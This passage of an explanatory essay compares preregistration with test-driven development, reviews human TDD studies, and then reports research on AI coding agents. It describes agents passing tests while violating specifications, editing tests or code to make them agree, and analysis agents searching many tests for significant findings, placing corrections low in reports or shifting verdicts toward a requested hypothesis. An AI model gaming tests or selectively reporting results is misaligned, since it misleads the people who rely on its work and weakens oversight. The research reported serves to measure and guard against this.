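Gundersen's objections about conferences concern how AI researchers publish, and two workshops have shown that a different arrangement is possible. According to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reviewed experimental protocols before the results existed, and a successor did the same. In software engineering, *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) proposes a standard form for registered reports. Gundersen closed his column by inviting someone to submit the first registered report in AI and asking where they could send it. *Nature*, which publishes AI research, is now one possible venue.

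## Test-driven development and its evidence

Reviewers help to set the criterion for a registered report. In test-driven development (TDD), programmers usually set it themselves, a few minutes before they try to meet it. Kent Beck's *Canon TDD* sets out the method. Beck, a programmer who demonstrated TDD at a conference in 1995 and calls it a rediscovery, wrote the post because people kept criticising something else under the same name. His steps are:

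1. List the cases that the new code should handle.
2. Turn one of them into an automated test, which fails because the code does not exist yet.
3. Change the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass.
4. Tidy the code if necessary, without changing what it does. Programmers call this refactoring.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

### A worked example

Suppose a library charges 25p for each day a book is overdue, up to £5. A programmer writing a function to calculate this fee lists four cases and works through them in order.

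| Test | Expected fee | Result before the change | Change to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days late | 75p | Error, because there is no function | Always return 75 |
| 5 days late | 125p | 75p | Return 25 × days late |
| 40 days late | 500p | 1,000p | Never return more than 500 |
| 2 days early | 0p | −50p | Treat early returns as 0 days late |

The first change looks like cheating, but it is the least code that passes the test, and the second test rules it out. At the end, the function calculates

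fee = min(25 × max(days late, 0), 500).

The programmer might then tidy the code by replacing 25 and 500 with names such as "daily fee" and "maximum fee", and run all four tests again to check that nothing has broken.

To write the first test, the programmer had to decide that the function would take a number of days, not two dates, and return whole pence. Beck distinguishes these decisions about how other code will use the function from decisions about how it works inside, which he prefers to make later. The fourth case, a book returned early, needed a decision that the library's rule did not cover. Without it, the function would have calculated a fine of minus 50p for a book returned two days early.

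The four tests can miss some errors. If the programmer had written the limit as "charge £5 for anything more than 30 days late", every test would pass, but a reader who was 25 days late would pay £6.25. The tests also cover only this one function, so they would miss a mistake elsewhere in the program that miscounted the days. Misunderstandings are even harder to catch. If the library does not charge for Sundays and the programmer doesn't know this, the test and the code will contain the same mistake, and the test will pass.

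### How a test differs from a preregistered criterion

A TDD programmer sees each result at once and keeps trying until the code passes, which would be p-hacking if the test were a significance test. Ruth's p-value is evidence about whether the course improves memory, which her analysis cannot change, and her preregistration protects the inference from the p-value to the course's effect. The programmer, however, is building something, and the test is the goal. If the finished function returns 75p for a book that is three days late, it does so however many attempts the programmer needed.

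The number of attempts can still matter for cases that nobody tested. A programmer who keeps patching the code until four test answers are right may end up with a function that works only for those four cases, much as a theory can overfit its data.

Programmers may also revise the tests. If the library explains its rule about Sundays, the function will need two dates instead of a number of days, and the programmer will have to rewrite all four tests. In a preregistered study, researchers should disclose such a change as a deviation, but in TDD it is ordinary work. Beck calls it a mistake to write all the tests at the start, because the first working code may change the programmer's mind about the rest. He wants programmers to list the cases first, but expects the list to grow.

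Beck warns against two other revisions that defeat the purpose of a test: deleting the part that fails, and running the code and pasting its output into the test as the expected answer. Pasting in the output resembles HARKing and removes the double check that gives the method much of its value. Seeing each test fail first shows that it can detect a missing feature, but does not stop the programmer from weakening it afterwards.

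### Tests written by the customer

An acceptance test checks a whole feature from the user's point of view, and ideally the customer writes it or at least supplies the right answers. A librarian might specify that a book due on Friday and returned on Monday incurs a 50p fine, because the library doesn't charge for Sundays. The programmer's function would return 75p and fail the test. The test oracle is the librarian, who knows the library's rules and did not write the code, so the test is closer to an outside criterion.

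TDD itself does not require such tests. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes an extension of TDD, behaviour-driven development, which puts more emphasis on acceptance criteria and agreement with stakeholders. Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005) explain in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming* that an older method, Cleanroom, separates testing completely from programming and chooses test inputs to match the statistical pattern of real use. In their own experiment on TDD, they judged the finished programs with acceptance tests they had written themselves, rather than with the programmers' tests. The acceptance tests contained more than 350 separate checks and were not shown to the programmers.

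### Large benefits in industrial case studies

Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues reported some of the most impressive results for TDD in a 2008 study of three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM. *TDFlow* (2025), a paper on AI coding agents, still cites the study as evidence that TDD improves code. According to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009), the researchers compared each team with one that worked on the same product under the same higher-level manager but did not use TDD. None of the teams knew during development that they would be studied.

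The TDD teams had fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release. The ratios in Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD* imply reductions of 39% for IBM's device drivers, 62% for Windows, 76% for MSN and 91% for Visual Studio. Managers estimated that TDD added 15% to 35% to the initial development time.

Nobody assigned the teams to TDD at random, so the TDD teams may have had better programmers or easier work. The comparison teams may also have done little testing of any kind. In Microsoft's *Test driven development is good*, a developer from the MSN project summarised the finding as TDD taking more time than "just hacking out code" but improving quality. *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, by Maximilien and Williams, reports that an earlier TDD project had about half as many defects as a similar system tested ad hoc. These studies are good evidence that frequent, systematic testing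 helps, but they cannot isolate the effect of writing the tests first.

In IBM's longest study of TDD, *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien followed a team through five years and ten releases and found a sustained improvement in quality. But the team did not practice strict TDD, because it wrote its tests "before or while" it wrote the code.

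An early experiment by Boby George and Laurie Williams had a similar problem. They had 24 professionals write a small program, and the programs written with TDD passed 18% more of the researchers' tests but took 16% longer to write. The other programmers were supposed to test at the end, but as Erdogmus and colleagues point out, most of them never did, so in practice the experiment compared testing with not testing.

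A meta-analysis cannot remove this problem if most of the studies it combines share it. *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies by Rafique and Misic, found that TDD had a small positive effect on quality and little or no effect on productivity. Both the gain in quality and the loss of productivity were much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones. Productivity also fell more where the TDD group had put much more effort into testing than the comparison group, which suggests that some of these studies were measuring the effect of the amount of testing as well as its timing.

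Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, list 36 earlier studies of TDD and quality. Of these, 29 compared TDD with a "waterfall" process, in which programmers write all the code before testing any of it. Only five compared it with a process that also used short cycles but put the tests after the code. Santos and colleagues could express the results of four of these five as percentages. Two slightly favoured writing tests last, one favoured TDD by 2.5%, and one favoured TDD by 96% but had only one programmer.

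### Experiments that keep the cycles short

Erdogmus and colleagues ran one of those five studies, with third-year students in Turin who wrote a program to keep score in bowling. Both groups built it one small feature at a time and tested each feature before starting the next. The test-first group wrote a test before each piece of code, while the test-last group finished a feature and then wrote its tests. The analysis included 24 of the 35 students who took part.

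The test-first students wrote 52% more tests per hour on average, or 28% more excluding two test-last students who wrote none. The test-last group's programs scored 2% higher on quality on average, but the difference was not significant. The test-first students also completed 28% more features per hour, but this was not significant either, even though the researchers had relaxed the usual 5% cut-off to 10% because the sample was small.

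Erdogmus and colleagues still concluded that TDD appears to raise productivity by encouraging programmers to write more tests. In both groups, students who wrote more tests per hour also completed more features per hour. However, both measures divide by the hours a student worked, which ranged from a few to 25, so anyone who worked quickly would tend to score well on both. A 2014 replication by Fucci, Turhan and Oivo, *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*, found the same link among 34 students but no advantage for TDD in the number of tests, quality or productivity.

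Professionals did not clearly benefit either. *An Industry Experiment on the Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality* (Tosun, Dieste and colleagues, 2017) reports on 24 employees trained at three sites of the Finnish security company F-Secure. They first wrote a program that steers a vehicle around a grid, with the tests written after the code. They then used TDD to write the bowling program and add features to an existing music application. Quality did not differ significantly between the two methods. With TDD, the employees were more productive on the bowling program and much less productive on the music application. But because everyone used the same method for each task, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of TDD from task difficulty.

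In the largest test, Santos and colleagues ran 12 experiments with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. Participants used both TDD and a test-last process with equally short cycles, and the researchers measured quality the same way throughout. Programmers new to TDD did slightly better when they wrote tests last, though the difference was not significant. TDD lowered quality more for professionals than for students. Santos and colleagues suggest that professionals may be more resistant to change or less motivated, but they also note that professionals did better than students with tests last, which left more room for their quality to drop.

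*Improving Development Practices through Experimentation* (2018) reports an exception to this pattern, an experiment at the company Paf in which TDD outperformed both alternatives. The overall result also applies only to beginners, and TDD might help after more practice. *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development* (2018), a five-month study of students, offers limited evidence against that possibility. The students wrote more tests after learning TDD, but their programs were not significantly better and they did not work significantly faster.

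### Test order or small steps?

TDD combines writing tests first with working in very small steps. Small steps could help by themselves, because when a test fails after two minutes' work, the mistake is probably in the last few lines. Shore's *AoAD2 Practice*, a guide for programmers, makes this argument and adds that people take smaller steps as they get better at TDD. Even the Turin experiment did not fully separate the effect of test order from that of step size, because the test-first students wrote one test at a time while the others wrote all the tests for a feature in one go.

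Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to separate them with data from 39 professionals at workshops in two companies. Software in each programmer's editor recorded every edit and test run, and divided the work into cycles that ended when all the tests passed. For each programmer and task, the researchers calculated:

- the typical length of a cycle
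- how much the length varied
- the share of cycles in which the test came before the code
- the share of cycles spent on refactoring

Using 82 complete observations, they then looked at which of these predicted quality. They measured quality as the percentage of their own acceptance checks that the program passed.

Programmers who worked in shorter and steadier cycles wrote better programs. The share of test-first cycles had no clear relationship with quality (correlation 0.12, p = 0.29), and the researchers' procedure for selecting the simplest adequate model dropped it when predicting both quality and productivity.

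In the final model, quality drops by 0.34 percentage points for each extra minute of typical cycle length. Shortening cycles from about 49 minutes, the longest in the data, to the average of eight would therefore add about 14 points, and a further cut to five minutes would add only one more. Fucci and colleagues conclude that TDD's benefits may come from small, steady steps rather than from writing tests first. They advise programmers to use whichever order they prefer, as long as they keep writing tests and keep cycles short.

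The evidence that order doesn't matter is weaker than this advice suggests, partly because the programmers often didn't write tests first when told to. About three quarters of the observations came from sessions in which they were supposed to use TDD, but they typically wrote the test first in only a third of their cycles. The estimate is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the standard error in the full model shows that, for a programmer who does no refactoring, the data cannot exclude a difference of about 14 points in either direction between writing tests first in half the cycles and never doing so.

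The evidence for small steps is limited in a different way, because nobody assigned the programmers to short or long cycles. In an earlier study, Matthias Müller and Andreas Höfer found that the length and steadiness of cycles most distinguished TDD experts from novices. Short cycles may therefore reflect a programmer's skill rather than improve the program. The task could also have affected both cycle length and quality, since adding to an existing application of about 1,000 lines probably lengthened the cycles and lowered the scores, and the model did not adjust for this. Even with refactoring included, the model explained only about 12% of the variation in quality.

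Refactoring, which is supposed to improve code, was associated with lower quality. Fucci and colleagues suspect that their software could not distinguish pure refactoring from sessions in which programmers also added new, untested features.

Two controlled experiments by Matjaž Pančur and Mojca Ciglarič provide some independent support for the conclusion about order. They kept step size similar in both groups and found no evidence that writing tests first affected quality or productivity. For step size, the better evidence is an experiment by Itir Karac and colleagues that Ghafari, Gross and colleagues (2020) describe in *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* Graduate students new to TDD wrote significantly better programs when the researchers divided the task description into smaller pieces. Because the researchers chose the descriptions, the students' own working habits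 are a less likely explanation for the result. However, a more detailed description may also have told the students more about what the program should do.

Writing tests first may still have benefits that these experiments could not detect. The professionals in the workshops received a fixed and complete list of requirements, so they had less chance to find a gap in the rules, as the library's programmer did with early returns. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They also measured only whether the programs worked after a session of a few hours, not how easy the code would be to change a year later.

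### Why the results conflict

Researchers have also given programmers very different tasks. Santos and colleagues found that the task largely determined quality. Most experiments use short exercises that programmers write from scratch, such as the bowling program, but most professional work is changing existing software. Ghafari and colleagues report that a team at Nokia Siemens Networks that had used TDD for three years thought it unsuitable for fixing bugs, especially those that are hard to reproduce.

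More realistic studies of TDD have tended to be less controlled. Tosun and colleagues describe a review that scored 41 studies for rigour and for relevance to real work. The rigorous but less realistic studies, nearly all of them experiments, mostly found no difference between TDD and writing tests last. Seven case studies and two surveys scored well on both measures, and in these the developers perceived an improvement in quality. Some of TDD's benefits may appear only in long projects, where researchers have the least control over who uses TDD and what it is compared with. Developers who chose TDD may also be inclined to think that it worked.

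Skill can affect the comparison in either direction. Most participants had a few days to a few months of experience with TDD, so an experiment may measure the difficulty of learning a new habit. *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (2018), which covers four experiments at two companies, found that programmers with more testing experience had a larger advantage when they wrote tests last. They may already have been good at working that way.

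Many programmers who are supposed to use TDD don't follow it closely. Ghafari and colleagues cite a study that recorded the work of 2,443 developers over two and a half years. Only 2.2% of the sessions in which they ran tests contained strict TDD, and even developers who said they used TDD did so inconsistently. If TDD works only when programmers follow it, weak adherence could hide its benefit. In the 2014 replication, students in the TDD group who followed the cycle more closely wrote slightly better programs, but adherence explained only 13% of the variation in quality, and the link was significant only at the 10% level.

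Researchers also measure quality in different ways. Suppose a program passes 5 of the 15 checks for one feature (33%), 2 of the 10 for a second (20%) and 8 of the 10 for a third (80%). The 2016 dissection averages the pass rates of all features that pass at least one check, so it would score this program at 44%. The 2005 experiment counts only features that pass at least half of their checks, so it would drop the first two and score the program at 80%.

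The results of a TDD experiment can also depend on how quality is measured. *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues, 2023) found that changing the set of acceptance tests in the F-Secure experiment had a major effect on both the scores and the comparison between TDD and writing tests last. No standard set exists, so researchers usually write their own, which gives them the same kind of freedom as a psychologist choosing among measures of memory. Most reports of TDD experiments do not include the tests, so readers cannot check whether a different set would have changed the result.

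## Tests written first when an AI agent writes the code

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and revises its work with little human direction. It can follow Beck's steps as a programmer would, but it can make many more attempts in the same time, so it has more chances to produce code that fits the listed cases and little else. The agent often writes the tests too, so the same misreading of the request can end up in both the tests and the code. An agent told to make the tests pass may also treat that as the goal, instead of meeting the specification, which describes what the program should do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that agents sometimes pass the tests while violating the specification.

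### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

Suppose a library charges 25p a day for overdue books, up to £5, and an agent writes code that wrongly applies the limit only after 30 days. Someone then asks the agent for tests, and it chooses to test a book that is 25 days late. If it works out the expected answer from its code, it gets 25 × 25p = £6.25, and the test passes despite the mistake. If it works from the library's rule, it gets £5, and the test fails and exposes the mistake.

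Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. They had five language models write ten solutions to each of the short Python problems in three public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers). They kept only programs that ran but gave wrong answers, and dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, because those faults were too easy to find. They then chose the hardest remaining program for each problem and had the models write tests for it. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

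Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation, given only the task description. All five models did better with the description alone, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

Showing a model the description as well as the code barely helped. On average, fault detection was 15 points lower with only the code than with only the description, and 13 points lower with both, so a model that can see the code seems to make little use of the description. Prompts that told the models to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests did not close the gap. When prompted to check its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly 80% more of them than it did from the description alone, but they caught fewer faults.

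Both kinds of test ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average, so the tests written after the code did not miss faults because they left parts of the program untried. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others did, but still detected more faults. This suggests that the difference came from the expected answers, as in the library example, although the researchers did not directly measure whether those answers were correct.

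The arrangements that Konstantinou and colleagues compared differed in whether the model had seen the program it was testing. They call the better arrangement, in which it had not, "test-driven", and conclude that the order of code and tests matters. But the faulty programs existed before the models wrote any tests, and no model used the tests to write code. Writing the tests first is one way to guarantee that nobody copied the answers from the code. A tester who writes them after the code is finished, without reading it, should have the same advantage. Philosophers reached a similar view of prediction when they began asking whether the theorist had used the data rather than when the data arrived.

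It doesn't guarantee that the answers are right. Even the tests from a new conversation missed three quarters of the faults, and a model that misreads a request once may misread it the same way again. The 25% catch rate can't be applied to everyday code, because the researchers chose faults that were hard to catch. They also used short exercises and mostly small, cheap models, and stronger models might write better tests.

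### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents differ widely in whether they write tests when given the choice. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source Python projects. The instructions recommended testing unusual cases but left the details to the agents. A problem counted as solved if the agent's code passed the benchmark's own tests.

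| Model | Problems for which it wrote a test file | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 solved nearly as many problems as the best model but almost never wrote a test file. It could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it, so the table does not show that it left its work unchecked.

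Many of the files were also not tests in Beck's sense. They contained far more commands to print a value than assertions, which compare a value with an expected answer. For each problem it solved after writing test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print commands and five assertions. A print command does not specify an expected answer, so the code cannot fail it. The agents mostly used these files to explore how the program behaved, which is useful but does not set a criterion for judging the code.

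Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions, asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files and telling Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to. GPT-5.2 went from writing tests for 12 problems to writing them for nearly all 500. It solved 359 both times, though 27 of the problems it solved were different the second time. Gemini solved five fewer than before, DeepSeek nine fewer and Kimi 13 fewer, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Kimi also read 49% less text per problem, which makes it much cheaper to run.

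The data don't rule out a real loss. For Kimi, they are consistent with anything from a drop of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model attempted each problem only once per set of instructions, and some software versions differed. Still, if the tests agents write for themselves contributed much to their success, GPT-5.2 should have improved.

### Tests that change along with the code

An agent that writes its own tests may get them wrong, so when a test fails, either the test or the code could be at fault. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads the surrounding project, writes tests for a missing function, and only then writes the function. After running the tests, it can revise the function, the tests or both. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, or stops earlier if it judges the work finished.

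The researchers tried this on 455 functions from eight Python projects. A function counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests, which the agent could neither see nor run. TDD-Agent did better than a widely used general coding agent with each of the three models they used.

| Model | General coding agent | TDD-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.2% | 90.8% |
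| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0% | 59.3% |

Writing the tests first seems to account for only a small part of this. When Yu and colleagues asked the models to write tests before the code on 224 standalone programming problems, without revision, the success rate was 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than with the same prompt without the tests. On the project functions, a single round of tests and code also brought only a limited gain. The full method beat every reduced version, including one that froze the tests after the agent wrote them, by at least 6 points with GPT-5-mini, 9 with DeepSeek and 2 with Qwen. Repeated feedback seems to matter more than whether the tests or the code come first, as in the experiments on human programmers.

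In TDD-Agent, the agent can rewrite its tests, so they are closer to working notes than to a criterion fixed in advance. The project's own tests were the fixed criterion. They were needed because most of the functions that failed them had passed the agent's final tests, and anyone who relied on the agent's tests would have counted those functions as successes.

An agent can also have good reason to change a test. Suppose it lowers the expected fine for a book that is three days late from 75p to 50p. This improves the test if the agent has just learned that the library doesn't charge for Sundays, but the same edit makes the test worthless if the agent made it because its code kept returning 50p. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, point out that telling these cases apart requires a record of each edit and the reason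 for it, and evidence from elsewhere about whether the original requirement still stands.

Clinical trial registers deal with the same problem by keeping every version of an entry, and version-control software can do this for test files. A reader could then treat each change to a test's expected answer as a deviation and ask for the reason. But this would catch only some of the failures. Yu and colleagues found that the agent had broken correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or discarded a valid test to suit wrong code, in fewer than 10% of the failed cases. More often, its tests had never covered the missing behaviour, so locking them at the start would not have helped.

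### Who supplies the answers and who can change them

Liang and colleagues reviewed 87 research and supporting records on tests and language models, up to September 2026. They conclude that what a result shows depends on four things: whether the tests came before the code, where the expected answers came from, who could edit the tests, and who could see the tests used for the final evaluation. Describing a method as test-driven does not specify any of the last three.

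Test-first methods vary widely in their tasks and in where their tests come from. TGen gives a model a benchmark's public tests along with the task. UniTrans translates programs between programming languages and gets the expected outputs for its tests by running the original program. TDFlow repairs bugs, starting from tests that reproduce them.

| Method | Source of the expected answers | May the model edit the tests? | Final evaluation |
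|---|---|---|---|
| TGen | The benchmark | No | Private tests |
| UniTrans | The original program | Unclear | Separate benchmark tests |
| TDFlow | People or the model | Not once they exist | Depends on who wrote the tests |
| TDD-Agent | The model | Yes | The project's own tests |

The original program in UniTrans provides independent answers, but only about what that program does. If it overcharges readers who are 25 days late, a perfect translation will overcharge them too.

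Three of these distinctions have close counterparts in preregistration. The fourth, access to the final evaluation, comes up less often there because a researcher has to know the primary outcome to measure it. Knowing it does little harm if the researcher can't control how patients respond. A coding agent, however, controls the program completely and can shape it around any test it sees. A hidden test shows whether the program also works in cases the agent has not seen.

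Giving a model tests does not ensure that it uses them. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which the model Qwen3.6-27B had to follow one of two rules. When the researchers described the rule in words, the model followed it every time. When only the tests conveyed the rule, it switched correctly between the two rules in 61% of the pairs.

Telling an agent to use TDD has had mixed results. In a 100-task experiment that the survey also covers, an agent solved 31% of tasks with or without the instruction, but with it the agent broke 9.9% of existing tests, up from 6.1%. When the agent also received a map of which tests a change might affect, it broke only 1.8%, although it solved slightly fewer tasks (29%). In other experiments, one written guide to TDD raised an agent's score from three to four out of 14 on one set of tasks, and another guide lowered it from eight to seven out of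 ten on a different set. With numbers this small, both changes could easily be due to chance.

The agent also has to interpret a failed test correctly. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports that test-driven methods raised the accuracy of AI-built web applications by about 16 points in one setting. The methods produced no consistent gain when the model Qwen3.5 both wrote the application and interpreted the test failures. Its mistaken verdicts led to unnecessary repairs, which used up its attempts before it reached the real defects.

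### When the tests and the specification disagree

Tests can be wrong even when people wrote them beforehand and the agent never sees them. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, draws its tasks and tests from the history of real projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200.

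Some tests reject correct programs because they require details missing from the request, while others accept programs that do only part of the job. Some requests leave out or contradict what the tests require. The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks and failed only about 144, so it must have passed dozens of the broken ones.

According to OpenAI, developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change and never meant them to judge every possible solution. These human-written tests depended on a single implementation, much as the models' tests did in the July 2026 experiment. OpenAI has now withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

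### What human maintainers accept

The maintainers who decide which changes go into a project usually want more than code that passes its tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

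The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted its results so that a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

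The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. In other cases they thought the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed the kind of fault they were meant to catch. METR does not conclude that agents cannot produce acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

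Newer benchmarks try to include maintainers' objections in the scoring criterion. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution scores zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would consider essential. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition sells its own coding agent, but the same two models also led in Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), scoring 67.3% and 63.7% on 100 tasks written by working engineers. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so these scores do not estimate how much everyday AI code a maintainer would accept.

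Pigott also tested the graders before using them. Each grader had to give full marks to a reference solution and none to the unchanged project. For nearly half the tasks, the grader also had to classify other solutions correctly, including deliberately lazy ones. This goes further than the TDD habit of watching a test fail first. Criteria this careful take a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts the time spent on the benchmark's first version at 40 hours per task.

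Outside benchmarks, developers often accept AI changes with much less scrutiny. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes) involving build code, the scripts that assemble a program from its parts. Developers merged 61.4% of them, mostly without edits and as soon as the automated checks passed. They praised some of the changes, so quick approval did not always mean indifference.

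But a merged change is weak evidence that a person examined the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human pull requests within the same projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Most of the AI pull requests received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that before approving AI-written changes they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests. These are self-reports, and the GitHub data suggest that many AI changes receive no such scrutiny.

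## Advance commitment when AI agents analyse the data

A coding agent can also run a statistical analysis. Given a data file and a question, it inspects the data, writes and runs the code, and reports an answer. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. In statistical analysis, unlike in programming, repeated attempts can produce a false positive.

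### Significant findings in data without effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme to see how often agents report chance findings. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half randomly assigned to the programme, and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers gave the data to four agents and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up time, the group of participants and the control variables.

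| Agent | Reports with a significant finding | Tests the agent said it had run (median) | Significant reports that opened with a corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 10% |

The individual analyses were sound. In a related simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs Luna had written on thousands of new datasets with no effects, and the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The false positives came from choosing among analyses after seeing the results. Nine outcomes at two times give 18 tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant 60% of the time, even without any subgroup analyses.

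The prompt encouraged this with instructions to explore the data and a request for something compelling, so the figures don't show what an agent would do if asked to test one named outcome. The agents didn't hide what they had done. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests, and Luna corrected 58%. But they usually put the correction further down in the report, and between 31% and 85% of the significant reports, depending on the agent, opened without any concrete reason to doubt the finding.

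The corrections were also unstable. In a separate test with real data on minimum wages, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers reran Sol on random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Simmons and colleagues rejected such corrections in 2011 because of this problem. An agent's log lists the tests it ran, but not the ones it would have run if the data had looked different.

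In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with the two agents. The agents generally refused when asked outright to produce a significant result, but searched through many analyses when the request presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. Similarly, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that AI scientist systems, which carry out whole research projects with little human direction, sometimes chose which result to report after seeing the results.

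Findings about particular agents can go out of date quickly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents pro- or anti-immigration personas and found that agents with different personas searched different sets of analyses. Many of the resulting reports still passed a review of their methods. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 acceptable reports had a significant finding that suited the persona. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. Yet GPT-6-Luna found something significant in 98% of the empty datasets, so an agent's resistance to one kind of pressure is a poor guide to how it will respond to another.

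### Choosing the analysis and choosing the verdict

An agent can also reach a biased conclusion without changing its estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* by running Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human research teams had already tested this question on identical data, with widely varying results. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, carried out its analyses and gave a verdict on the hypothesis.

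With a neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs. When the researchers told it to explore defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20. Its estimates hardly changed. The share that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 19% to 26%, which could easily be chance. Codex, given the same instruction, went from three supporting verdicts to five. A milder prompt, telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support, had little effect on either agent's verdicts.

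Alizadeh and colleagues think Claude Code's verdicts changed mainly because it committed to a decision rule less often, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. Eleven of the 20 plans written under the neutral prompt contained an explicit rule, compared with eight of the 20 written under the instruction to find support. Of the 12 plans without a rule in the second group, at least ten led to a supporting verdict.

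This can't be the whole explanation. If 18 runs ended in support and only 12 had no rule, then at least six runs with a rule ended in support as well. Codex, meanwhile, wrote no explicit decision rules under the neutral prompt, and its verdicts were still fairly stable when the prompt changed. Nobody held Claude Code to its plans, either. Only two of the 20 conclusions it wrote under the instruction quoted a rule from the plan, and even under the neutral prompt it ran 2.6 times as many analyses as its plans implied. (The human teams ran 1.8 times as many as theirs.)

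The experiment covers one question and two agents, and the instruction was close to a request for a biased verdict. Still, it shows that a registration for an agent's analysis would have to specify how to interpret the regression's result, as well as the regression itself. A rule for that interpretation is weak protection if the agent both writes and applies it. Someone else could apply it, or an ordinary program could, since a rule such as "four of six" needs no judgement.

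### Registration when an analysis takes minutes

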